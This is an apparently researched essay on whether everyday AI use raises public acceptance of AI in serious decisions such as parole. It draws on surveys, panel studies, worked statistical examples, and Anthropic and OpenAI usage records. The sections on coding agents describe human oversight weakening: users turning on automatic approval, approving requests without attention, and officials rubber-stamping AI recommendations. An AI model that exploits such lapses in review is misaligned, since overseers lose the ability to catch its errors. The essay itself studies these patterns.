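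In Annenberg's surveys, the share of respondents who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. It rose by 11 points among non-users of AI and by 12 points among both light and heavy users. Because the increases were so similar, the cause was probably something that reached people regardless of how much they used AI, such as news about electricity bills or local campaigns. Nearly all of the respondents, 1,241 people, took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the shift.

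The age differences in Pew's survey conflict with the simple version of habituation. Among adults under 30, 66 percent used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48 percent of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of the older group. Women and men used chatbots about equally, but women were half as likely as men to expect a positive effect. Asian Americans used chatbots most and were the most optimistic, and richer people also tended to use them more and be more optimistic. A group's level of use is therefore a poor guide to its opinion. These figures don't show that using AI makes young people more pessimistic. They may worry about AI because they are looking for their first jobs, and they might worry even more if they didn't use it.

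Outside the United States, one trend points toward greater acceptance. The Center for Social Informatics at the University of Ljubljana surveyed 1,435 people in Slovenia in May 2026. Generative AI use among adult internet users had risen from 51 percent in 2025 to 80 percent, and the share who thought there was too little regulation of AI had fallen from 45 to 38 percent. Intensive users were twice as likely to be enthusiastic about AI's future as to be concerned, while among users in general, concern was far more common than enthusiasm.

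Slovenes' trust in AI services fell over the same year, among both new and existing users, which suggests that they had not simply got used to AI and relaxed. Fewer than one in five trusted the European Union or Slovenia to regulate AI appropriately, so some people may have stopped asking for more rules because they doubted the rules would be any good. Even people who want fewer rules for chatbots may not want AI to decide who gets a loan.

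Attention to the dangers of AI surged in September 2026. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in early October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

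About two-thirds of Americans had already told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, so there is little sign that opinion on this question changed in September. Pew's result isn't strictly comparable with these figures because its survey offered a "not sure" option, which about a fifth of people chose. Opinions about the pace of AI are also a poor guide to opinions about delegation. A person could want AI under human control and still accept a loan decision made by AI and reviewed by a bank employee.

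### How much a rise in use could change the total

Most of these national figures were flat or falling while use grew. To see what that implies for habituation, split the total into two groups:

total acceptance = share of users × acceptance among users + share of non-users × acceptance among non-users

Suppose 12 percent of AI users and 6 percent of non-users would let AI make a certain decision. These figures are invented but consistent with the Rutgers finding of fewer than one in ten. When half the population uses AI, total acceptance is 0.50 × 12 + 0.50 × 6, or 9.0 percent. When use rises to 72 percent, as it did between the two Rutgers surveys, it becomes 0.72 × 12 + 0.28 × 6, or 10.3 percent.

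This assumes the best case for habituation: use causes the entire gap, and new users immediately become as accepting as existing ones. Acceptance is twice as high among users as among non-users, and use has grown by almost half, but overall acceptance has risen by only 1.3 points. That rise equals the growth in use (22 percentage points) multiplied by the gap in acceptance (6 points), or 0.22 × 6.

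Few surveys could detect so small a change. The difference between two surveys the size of Annenberg's, with about 1,300 people each, would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points after weighting. Even with the roughly 5,000 people in each Rutgers survey, the margin would be more than 1 point before weighting and larger after it. The total could therefore look flat even if habituation had the effect its proponents expect.

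Suppose use has no effect on acceptance, and the 12 percent figure is higher only because people who already liked AI tried it first. Acceptance among users would then fall as ordinary non-users started using AI, even if nobody changed their mind.

| | Use at 50 percent | Use at 72 percent, if use causes the gap | Use at 72 percent, if use has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance among users | 12 | 12 | 10.2 |
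| Acceptance among non-users | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.0 |

A survey that asked about delegation in both years and split the answers by AI use could test for that fall among users. But the difference between 12 and 10.2 percent is also small, and the people who start using AI may not be typical non-users. If the non-users most open to delegation start first, acceptance falls in both groups while the total stays the same.

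NORC's surveys allow a similar calculation with real data, though about whether people think AI will make society better. Between August and November 2025, the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 42 to 38 percent. In August, 59 percent of daily users were optimistic, compared with 20 percent of those who had never used it. If the share of optimists at each level of use had stayed the same as in August, the growth in use would have raised the national share by only about 1 point. NORC found 37 percent in both months and described opinion as stable. That stability fits either explanation, even though the gap between users and non-users is several times as large as in the invented example.

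Flat overall acceptance during a period of growing AI use can rule out a large effect of use, provided nothing else lowered acceptance at the same time. If use raised acceptance from 6 to 46 percent, the growth in use from 50 to 72 percent would add nearly 9 points to overall acceptance, enough for any of these surveys to detect. Flat acceptance also rules out the claim that habituation has already changed what the public as a whole will accept. The survey evidence contradicts a government that cites widespread chatbot use as evidence of consent to AI parole decisions.

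The survey evidence can't rule out a small effect, an effect confined to daily users, one that takes longer than the few years since chatbots became popular, or a larger effect that something else cancelled out. Such cancelling could easily happen, since Swiss support for "AI only" decisions fell by 1.2 points between 2022 and 2023, almost exactly the amount that rising use added in the example. Yes-or-no questions would also miss people who still say no, but less firmly. To find out whether any of this is happening, researchers have to question the same people before and after they start using AI.

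## Panel studies that follow the same people

A survey that questions people once can only compare different people, while the habituation claim is about how each person changes over time. The two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, researchers might ask Ruth and Tom twice, a year apart, how many days a week they use AI and how acceptable they find AI parole decisions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

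| | Days of use, first survey | Days of use, second survey | Acceptance, first survey | Acceptance, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Tom | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Each time, Ruth used AI on four more days than Tom and was two points more accepting, a between-person difference of half a point per extra day. If Ruth has always liked new technology, that could explain the whole gap. Over the year, however, both added two days of use and became 0.2 points less accepting, a within-person change of −0.1 points per extra day.

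In *Who lets AI take over*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about delegating socially important roles to AI. Data like these can show what kinds of people are willing to delegate, but even a sample this large can't show whether any of them would become more willing after a year of using a chatbot.

### What the statistical models estimate

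A fixed-effects model compares people only with themselves. It subtracts each person's own average from each of their answers and looks for a link between the remainders:

acceptance now − own average acceptance = *W* × (use now − own average use) + error

Ruth averages 6 days of use and 3.9 points of acceptance. In the first survey she is one day below her average use and 0.1 points above her average acceptance, and in the second she is one day above and 0.1 points below. Tom differs from his own averages by the same amounts, so *W* is −0.1. Subtracting Ruth's averages removes the effect of anything about her that stays constant, such as her upbringing or a steady liking for gadgets.

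Following the same people does not remove the effects of events that affect everyone. Ruth and Tom increased their use by the same amount, so a scandal about AI in the courts would explain their answers just as well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need people whose use changed by different amounts. If a third person still used AI one day a week and their score also fell by 0.2 points, the scandal would be the better explanation.

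A within-between model estimates both comparisons at once:

acceptance now = constant + *W* × (use now − own average use) + *B* × own average use + error

For Ruth and Tom, *W* is again −0.1 and *B* is 0.5. A headline that "AI use predicts acceptance" could be based on either number, but only *W* is relevant to habituation.

Cross-lagged models deal with the order of events. They predict each person's present acceptance and present use from the previous survey:

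acceptance now = *a* × acceptance last time + *b* × use last time + error

use now = *c* × use last time + *d* × acceptance last time + error

If *b* is positive, heavier users are more accepting now than lighter users who were equally accepting last time. If *d* is positive, people who were more accepting last time went on to use AI more.

The standard cross-lagged panel model tests whether AI use in one survey predicts attitudes in the next, after adjusting for earlier attitudes. It doesn't fully separate change from stable differences between people. A questionnaire measures a person's enthusiasm for AI imperfectly, and heavy use is further evidence of that enthusiasm. Use therefore helps to predict later answers even if it never changed the person's mind. A newer version, the random-intercept model, separates out each person's stable level first, but it needs at least three surveys. Neither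 version can rule out a cause that changes along with use, such as a new job at a firm where everybody is excited about AI.

### Six surveys of Americans, mostly AI users

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, ran the panel best suited to studying habituation. It recruited 1,007 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and surveyed them every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. The researchers chose the United States because Apple was about to add AI features to its devices there, which meant many people would encounter AI without looking for it.

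IWM's *Database API Reference* lists the questions. In every wave, people reported whether and how often they used AI, and users rated their trust in their favorite system. Everyone also rated ten statements about AI decisions on a scale of 1 to 5. Three were about whether they would trust AI to make important financial, medical or legal decisions for them if they couldn't decide themselves. Another was about everyday choices, such as what to buy and where to eat. People also said how much help they wanted from AI with eight pieces of writing, including a work email, a job application and a condolence card.

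The same people answered questions about emails and medical decisions up to six times in ten months, which comes close to providing the data needed to test for habituation. But the panel's standard measure of attitudes to AI decisions averages all ten statements, so it could rise even if views on medical decisions stayed the same. The institute has published the individual answers, so researchers can avoid this problem by analysing the three high-stakes statements separately.

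Even those three statements differ from parole decisions, because they concern only a person's own affairs when that person can't decide. Someone might accept AI in that situation because the alternative is a careless relative. IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* also defined AI as language-based systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, along with assistants such as Siri and Alexa, so few people were probably thinking of prison risk scores.

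WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarized an article about a six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months, a description that matches this panel. According to the summary, people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced in personal contexts, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary includes no figures, so the size of the decline is unknown.

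The direction still counts against the simplest version of habituation, which predicts that people grow more willing to delegate the tasks they have practised most. The article describes "a calibration process", in which people learn where AI deserves their trust. That may be right, but researchers would have to compare people's willingness with how well AI did each task to establish it. People may have started to find it embarrassing to send a grieving friend a machine-written card, however good the card was. Writing a card also doesn't decide anyone's future, so the fall doesn't show what happened to opinion about AI in medicine or law.

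People may also misreport what they delegate. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* combines the panel's first wave with a separate experiment in which 397 people wrote texts with AI, and reports that participants tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed, especially to professional texts. Someone could therefore say in a survey that she delegates little while an assistant writes most of her emails.

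*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) refers to recent longitudinal studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. If the improvement caused this change, it wasn't habituation. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who organised events or meetings used an AI agent to help coordinate them. Their average comfort with letting AI handle planning tasks rose from roughly 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale. They said this was because the system's behavior had become more predictable and easier to understand, so they had learned about that particular agent.

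The two results needn't conflict. Over the same months, a person can grow comfortable with one agent that does one job well and decide against using AI in her letters to friends.

The institute's own researchers planned a more direct analysis of decisions. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes preregistered tests of whether a rise in a person's trust in their favorite AI predicts more willingness to let AI make decisions two months later, and whether losses of trust have larger effects than gains. The models separate changes within a person from differences between people. The abstract gives no results, and in early 2026 Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, listed several of the project's analyses as still in progress. Even a clear positive result would link trust to acceptance without showing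 whether routine use had produced the trust.

### What happens when half the panel leaves

Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, gives the number of participants in each wave and the share who used AI.

| Wave | Participants | Share using AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 1,007 | 76.1 |
| November 2024 | 768 | 80.3 |
| January 2025 | 658 | 82.8 |
| March 2025 | 611 | 82.5 |
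| May 2025 | 564 | 86.0 |
| July 2025 | 514 | 89.3 |

Ehrhardt gives a lower figure of 434 for the last wave, probably because the researchers changed whom they invited. At first, they invited only people who had answered the previous survey. According to IWM's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project*, after the third wave they again invited everyone from the first wave. If the 434 are the people who answered all six surveys, the other 80 had skipped at least one and come back. In that case, the panel lost 57 percent of its members if those 80 are counted as lost and 49 percent if they are not.

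Dropout alone could explain the apparent spread of AI use in the last column of the table. The first wave had about 766 users and 241 non-users, and the last had about 459 and 55. Those counts could occur without anyone starting or stopping AI use if 60 percent of the users and 23 percent of the non-users stayed in the study. The researchers noticed that many non-users remained non-users. Henestrosa also notes that the study excluded non-users who had no intention of starting, so the people least open to AI are largely missing.

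Average attitudes can mislead in the same way. Suppose the 434 people who stayed began with a willingness to delegate of 3.4 on a five-point scale and the 573 who left began at 2.6, for a starting average of 2.9. If everyone who stayed then drops to 3.2, the average rises by 0.3 even though every remaining person has become less willing.

Dropout may have pushed this panel's averages in both directions. Losing non-users would tend to raise them. But the panel also lost many of its better-educated members, which may have lowered the averages, since such people tend to be more favorable to AI in national surveys. The 514 people in the last wave averaged 4.15 on a six-step education scale, where 5 is a bachelor's degree. All 1,007 members averaged 4.37, so those missing from the last wave must have averaged about 4.6.

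A within-person model avoids these errors because it never compares those who stayed with those who left. But it can't show how the leavers' opinions changed after their last survey. People who came to like AI less may also have lost interest in answering questions about it, in which case the real fall in willingness was larger than the recorded one. The recorded fall could also be larger than the real one. Suppose that willingness fell by 0.2 points on average among the 434 who stayed. The other 573 would have needed an average rise of 0.15 for the whole panel to show no change. That is possible, but it would mean that people who left the study were becoming more willing while those who stayed were becoming less so.

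Losing participants also makes the estimates less precise. With 434 people instead of 1,007, the margin of error is about one and a half times as wide, and it is even wider for subgroups such as new users.

Answering the surveys may change the people who stay in the panel. Each wave asked users whether they felt queasy or suspected something "shady" when they used their favorite AI, and whether they feared AI would replace their skills. Someone who considers these questions every two months may become warier than someone who just uses the assistant. The people who skipped surveys and returned offer a partial check, because they answered the questions less often. If they became wary just as fast, the surveys probably did not cause the change.

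### Whether use or trust comes first

In *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, Zhang (2026) surveyed students at three Chinese universities every six months from June 2024 to December 2025. Of the 600 people first approached, 524 completed all four surveys. Every student had used generative AI before the study began, and almost all were women studying the humanities or social sciences.

The students' trust in AI fell at first, stayed low, and had risen above its starting level by the last survey. Their sense of how useful AI was also fell and then recovered. Experience would therefore have appeared to lower trust in a six-month study of these students but to raise it in an 18-month study. The Tübingen panel ended in July 2025 after only ten months, so it would have missed any similar late recovery among its members.

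The students' worries about AI's technical performance and handling of data fell at every survey, as Zhang had predicted from the mere exposure effect. Their ethical concerns, about academic integrity and fairness, fell steeply but later rebounded sharply, so getting used to AI did not permanently remove their moral doubts about it. Parole raises heavier moral questions than coursework does, so familiarity might be no more effective at producing lasting acceptance of AI parole decisions.

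The steady fall in technical worries is the best panel evidence for something like habituation, but it has several other possible causes. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released advanced free models, and universities went from banning AI to encouraging it within about two years. The study had no comparison group of non-users. Mere exposure should have its largest effect in the first weeks, and these students were already past that stage.

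Zhang found that students who trusted AI more in June 2024 were more likely to intend to keep using it 18 months later. A student whose trust was one standard deviation higher had an intention about 0.4 standard deviations higher (standardized coefficient 0.40). But the model didn't control for students' initial intentions. If trust and intention had a correlation of 0.6 in June 2024, and early and late intentions had a correlation of 0.65, those two correlations alone would produce a correlation of 0.39 (0.6 × 0.65) between early trust and later intention, even if trust changed nobody's plans. Zhang therefore presents the result as an association, not as an effect of trust on change in intention.

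The study also found that how far students had integrated AI into their work accounted for 23 percent of the link between using it and using it habitually. Much of the rest could come from repetition, which would fit the idea that people stop thinking about whether to open the assistant. But opening it automatically is different from accepting AI in serious decisions.

Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, provide better evidence about the order in which different kinds of trust develop. They surveyed American employees from various industries three times and fitted a cross-lagged model. Calculative trust, which rests on expected costs and benefits, predicted later cognitive trust, which rests on judgements about competence and reliability. Cognitive trust in turn predicted later affective trust, a more emotional attachment. Affective trust also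 predicted later cognitive trust, and cognitive trust predicted later calculative trust.

The sequence from calculative trust to warm feelings fits learning from results better than mere exposure as the main mechanism, since exposure could produce warmth without any judgement about benefits. The effects in the other direction suggest that people who feel attached to AI may then judge it more generously. Calculative trust also predicted more critical thinking about AI, while the other two kinds of trust did not, so someone whose trust has become mainly emotional may have less reason to revise it. However, the model relates the kinds of trust to one another, not to how much people used AI.

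Some of people's trust in AI may have little to do with AI itself. In *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times and analyzed the responses with within-between models. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes toward AI.

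This is a *B* result, a difference between people, and it fits the idea that trust in institutions accounts for part of the gap between users and non-users. A fixed-effects model would control for stable differences in political trust, but a sudden loss of trust after an election could still be mistaken for an effect of using AI. The same mistake is possible in the Tübingen panel, because its second wave began the day after the American presidential election of November 2024.

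### Dutch opinion on health, justice and the media

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions and public values, has surveyed people about algorithms in health care, the media and justice, the field that includes parole. Votta and de León's *AlgoSoc AI Opinion Monitor* describes five waves between March 2024 and May 2026, each with about 4,000 members of the LISS panel, a standing panel of Dutch households. The monitor aggregates the answers, so it shows national trends but not how individuals changed.

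Surveying the same people in several waves makes even the estimate of the national trend more precise. In the earlier example, rising AI use lifted acceptance of a decision from 9.0 to 10.3 percent. With two separate samples of 4,000 people, the margin of error for that change would be about 1.3 points, as large as the change. If the same 4,000 people answered both times and their answers had a correlation of 0.6, the margin would shrink to about 0.8 points, because most of the chance differences between samples would disappear. The Dutch panel could therefore detect a small rise that most surveys would miss, if enough people took part repeatedly.

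To find out whether AI use caused such a rise, researchers would have to record how much each person used AI in the same waves as the questions about justice. They would also have to link each person's answers across waves and compare people whose use grew with people whose use didn't.

### Which parts of the habituation chain panels have tested

Panel studies have tested part of the first condition, that routine use changes some attitude. Over months of use, people's trust, concerns and willingness to delegate sometimes rise and sometimes fall, but the studies do not separate the effect of use from the effects of better systems, new rules or the news.

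Zhang's students provide the most useful evidence on the third condition, that the change lasts. Their trust and ethical concerns both fell and then recovered within 18 months, so the early changes did not last.

The published results do not test the second condition, that the change reaches high-stakes decisions. Every wave of the Tübingen panel included questions about medical, financial and legal decisions, but the reported decline concerns tasks and disclosure. The fourth condition, that use itself is the cause, is also untested, because the employee panel study modelled kinds of trust and the European analysis modelled political trust.

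Researchers could use the Tübingen data for a first attempt at both. Among people who were not using AI in September 2024, they could compare how answers about medical decisions changed for those who later started and those who never did. Fewer than 241 people would be available, since many left the study or never took up AI, so the comparison would detect only a fairly large effect. The results would also still be skewed if the people who started using AI were already keener on it.

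The release of Apple Intelligence offers a way to separate the effect of using AI from enthusiasm for it. In the first wave, conducted before the release, participants reported whether they used an Apple device, and most owners had presumably not bought their phones for the coming features. If owners' acceptance of AI medical decisions then changed differently from other people's, enthusiasm for AI would be a less likely explanation. The comparison would understate any effect of the features, since many older devices couldn't run them and some owners would have ignored them.

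New panels could also record what happened when people used AI. Wheeler and colleagues suggest following people to see whether they keep the same limits on AI's authority after a successful delegation or a system failure. If acceptance rose equally fast after failures and successes, that would be much stronger evidence of habituation than a rise after successes alone.

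## How people delegate as they gain experience with deployed systems

Members of the Tübingen panel reported becoming less willing to delegate tasks to AI, but people's behaviour doesn't always match what they tell researchers. Records from deployed systems show which tasks people delegate in practice. The public could let AI make more decisions without becoming more accepting of it.

*Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) shows that a rule can quickly increase AI use without consistently improving people's opinion of it. The paper compares three years of an introductory computing course in which students could use AI to improve an essay. About two-thirds did so in 2024 and again in 2025, when it was voluntary. In 2026 the course policy changed to expect AI use, and the share rose to more than nine-tenths. Students' perceptions of AI did not become uniformly more positive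 over the three years. Most students used AI for style and grammar, so the study provides little evidence about delegating decisions.

### Store managers who moved apart

Information-systems researchers followed 875 store managers over time to see how willing they were to delegate tasks to AI. A manager's individual choices don't always reflect that willingness, since a reluctant manager may still delegate on a busy day. The researchers therefore used a hidden Markov model, which treats willingness as a hidden state inferred from a series of choices. The model estimates how often managers in each state delegate and how likely they are to move from one state to another.

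Suppose there are two states, and managers delegate 80 percent of the time when their willingness is high and 20 percent when it is low. If nothing is known about a manager and she delegates one task, the probability that her willingness is high rises from 50 to 80 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance of switching states before each new decision, the probability slips to 74 percent by the next one. If she then keeps a task for herself, it drops to 42 percent, and if she keeps another, to 16 percent. One refusal leaves her state in doubt, while two in a row suggest that it has probably changed. (These numbers are invented.)

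The managers showed signs of polarising. Those who recognised the AI's capability were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role. Managers kept appraising the AI's performance, and these appraisals changed their willingness to delegate, which in turn affected how capable they thought it was.

Learning from results explains the split between the groups better than repetition alone, which should have moved both in the same direction. But this learning could also preserve a mistaken first impression, since a manager who rarely uses the AI sees few results that might change her mind. Opposite changes like these could cancel out in an average.

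Lost skill could widen such a gap. In one mathematical model, people's skill grows with practice and decays without it, and they delegate more when AI outperforms them. They settle into either staying skilled or relying on AI permanently, depending largely on their early choices. Nobody has shown that this happened to the store managers. Managers who were keen to delegate tended to outperform the others, but this may be because good managers were quicker to see what the AI could do.

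A 2026 Harvard Business School working paper on 199 startup founders suggests that willingness to delegate to AI matters as much as beliefs about its capability, according to Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*. Two founders who agree about how good a system is may therefore still delegate very different amounts of work to it.

### More approval and more interruption

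The most detailed records come from software developers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent.

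Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. The two increases are compatible because someone who reviews every action can reject a bad one before it happens, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to stop it partway. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

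Experienced users may have become more watchful, but the increase in interruptions doesn't prove it. Suppose people interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21 percent when they approve them automatically. If automatic sessions rise from 20 to 40 percent of the total, and all sessions are equally long, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent without anyone's behaviour changing within either mode. If the real gap between the modes is smaller than 20 points, experienced users must also be interrupting more within at least one of them.

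Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder also reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

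The increase in automatic approval is also open to doubt, because the people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The study's figures on experience cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and it came out the following February, so those users must have averaged more than four sessions a day. Even if 20 percent of new users always approved automatically, the rest never did, and nobody ever changed, the automatic approvers would make up 40 percent of the people who reach 750 sessions, provided they were 2.7 times as likely to get there. That difference is plausible, because automatic approval makes it easier to run many sessions.

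Anthropic reads the gradual rise as a sign of accumulating trust, but acknowledges that its default setting may have contributed. Some people may have wanted more automation from the beginning but taken a while to change the setting. Manual approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research showing that users may approve permission requests without paying much attention. Such users give up little oversight when they switch to automatic approval.

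Better performance could also explain why people supervise less. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Among all users, the longest uninterrupted turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole reason for this growth, because it didn't jump when new models came out. But daily product improvements and a changing mix of users could also have produced a smooth increase.

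### Handing over whole tasks

Delegation has not risen steadily in usage data from ordinary chatbots. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmented when the user and the chatbot work on it together. The Decoder reports that automated use overtook augmented use for the first time in August 2025, then fell to 45 percent in the company's next report, against 52 percent for augmented use. The share of conversations in which the user simply gave an instruction and took the result fell from 39 to 32 percent.

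In chat, experience is associated with less delegation. In its March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to work through a task with Claude and much less likely to hand it over whole. Some of this difference may reflect the tasks each group brought, since a haiku takes less discussion than a fundraising plan.

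Experienced users keep more control in one Anthropic product and give up more in another, and product design may account for much of this. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in the company's chat and office products. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. A gap remained when the same model did the work, so people may hand over more just because they are using a different program. People who want to hand over a whole job may also choose Claude Code for that purpose.

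OpenAI's records show a clearer rise in the size of delegated tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for programming and other office work. It used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would take to complete each request from a small random sample of individual accounts. The first two columns of figures in the table show the percentage of active users who sent at least one request of each size in a month.

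| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth in requests per user that would produce the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 hour | 35.4 | 70.2 | 2.8 times |
| At least 8 hours | 2.1 | 25.6 | 14 times |

The last column is a check on whether more frequent use could explain these figures. A person who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one big one, even if her typical request stays the same. If all users were alike, a 2.8-fold increase in requests would explain the one-hour figures, but explaining the eight-hour figures would take a 14-fold increase. More frequent use is therefore unlikely to explain both, and people probably began asking for bigger pieces of work.

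Johnston and colleagues say that models improved and people gained experience over these months, and their figures don't separate the effects of the two. The figures also don't track a fixed group of users. Fewer than 1 percent of the individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so the Codex users were early adopters. Task length also isn't a reliable measure of seriousness, because a hobby website might take a person eight hours to build and a loan officer can reject an applicant in a minute.

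An employee's use of AI at work may reflect her manager's opinion of it more than her own. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex produced almost none of the AI output in January 2026 and about 20 percent by early April. Its share then rose to roughly 75 percent within a month. The company was promoting Codex at the time with training sessions and regular feedback. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes both automation imposed by management and experiments by staff.

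Delegation can also grow because people run out of time to check AI's work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many began building tools to monitor the agents instead. People in that position may leave more decisions to AI without changing their opinion of it.

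### Whether users move on to serious matters

In the learning-curves report, the tasks with the longest-standing Claude users included AI research, revising manuscripts and startup fundraising, while those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting party food. The report compares different people, so this doesn't show that individuals move from small delegations to large ones as they gain experience. Anthropic notes that early adopters may always have had more demanding work and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody had changed what they used Claude for.

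Microsoft's data has a similar weakness. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that use of the company's workplace assistant shifted from looking up information toward refining content between June and September 2025, and interpreted this as a sign that the assistant's role was deepening. The figures are shares of total use at each point, so an influx of new users with different jobs could have produced the shift.

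*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, found that participants moved from exploratory uses toward research, checking and regular work. Like the store managers, they didn't all change their use in the same way. Some kept up the creative and coding uses they had tried in the second wave, while others scaled back. None of the uses the study describes amounts to letting AI make a high-stakes decision.

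People bring serious personal matters to AI. Anthropic's June report shows that medical questions and requests for investment advice make up a larger share of conversations at weekends. These are requests for advice, and the record usually ends before the person decides anything, so a count of medical questions can't show whether people are consulting AI or delegating the decision to it.

Agents that can act on their own are a better source of evidence about delegation, but that evidence is also limited. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market operations at least doubled as a share of use among businesses building on Claude. However, the category includes monitoring markets, proposing investments and informing traders, which leave the final decision to someone else. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the riskiest groups of actions involved financial transactions,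 medical information and computer security. The company couldn't tell whether the trades had gone through, and it expected many of the riskiest actions to be tests. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 tools that let agents act on other systems. Software development accounted for 90 percent of downloads, with only slight expansion into higher-stakes areas such as financial transactions.

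None of these records tracks whether the same person goes from planning trips with AI to letting it decide a medical, financial or legal matter. Companies with several years of users' histories could look for that change, but they would also need to find out what people did after the conversations ended.

### Delegating one's own work and accepting decisions about others

Anthropic matched survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their recent sessions. Those who handed over whole tasks more often were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and other aspects of their work. The link hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how long people had used Claude, which is evidence against it merely reflecting early adopters' enthusiasm, though they could not rule out selection. The survey compared different people at one time and asked about their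 own careers. Surveying the same users again, with an added question about AI in parole decisions, would come much closer to testing whether routine use makes people more accepting of AI in serious decisions.

Even if people delegate much more to AI at work, they might not accept AI parole decisions, because parole lacks the conditions that make developers comfortable delegating. The developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* wanted agents to be reliable, bounded, observable and reversible before giving them more autonomy. Code usually meets those conditions, since a programmer can run it, see that it fails and restore the previous version. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of agent actions as irreversible. A prisoner who is wrongly refused parole can't get back the extra year in prison. A developer who applies the same conditions to both could automatically approve every agent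 action at work and still oppose AI parole decisions.

She also suffers much of the harm if her agent makes a mistake, and she can stop the agent. The prisoner can't stop the AI himself and depends on an official to notice its mistakes, so officials' behaviour may matter more than the public's. If a parole officer gradually starts approving the AI's recommendations without checking them, the AI in effect decides, even if the officer, the prisoner and most voters would all say that a person should.

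## Cases of AI moving from convenience to consequential uses

Facial recognition and self-driving cars have both been in public use long enough for pollsters to ask about them repeatedly. Both are convenient but can have serious consequences. People unlock their phones with facial recognition, and police use it to look for suspects. A self-driving taxi is an easy way to get home, but its decisions can injure or kill someone.

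### Facial recognition, from phones to policing

Privacy scholars have made the most detailed case that convenience can normalize a dangerous technology. In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Selinger and Rhee (2021) argue that people typically come to view surveillance favorably once it is widespread. They draw on findings in moral psychology that people tend to treat what is common as right.

*Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) extends this argument to the law. A "privacy nick" is a loss of privacy so small and ordinary that the law does not address it. What counts as a legal violation depends on social norms, which weaken as people get used to being watched. Each unaddressed intrusion can therefore make the next one seem more acceptable. The paper notes that people now use facial recognition to unlock phones, board flights and pay for groceries. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition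 Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog calls for a ban on facial recognition, partly because even benign uses can start this process.

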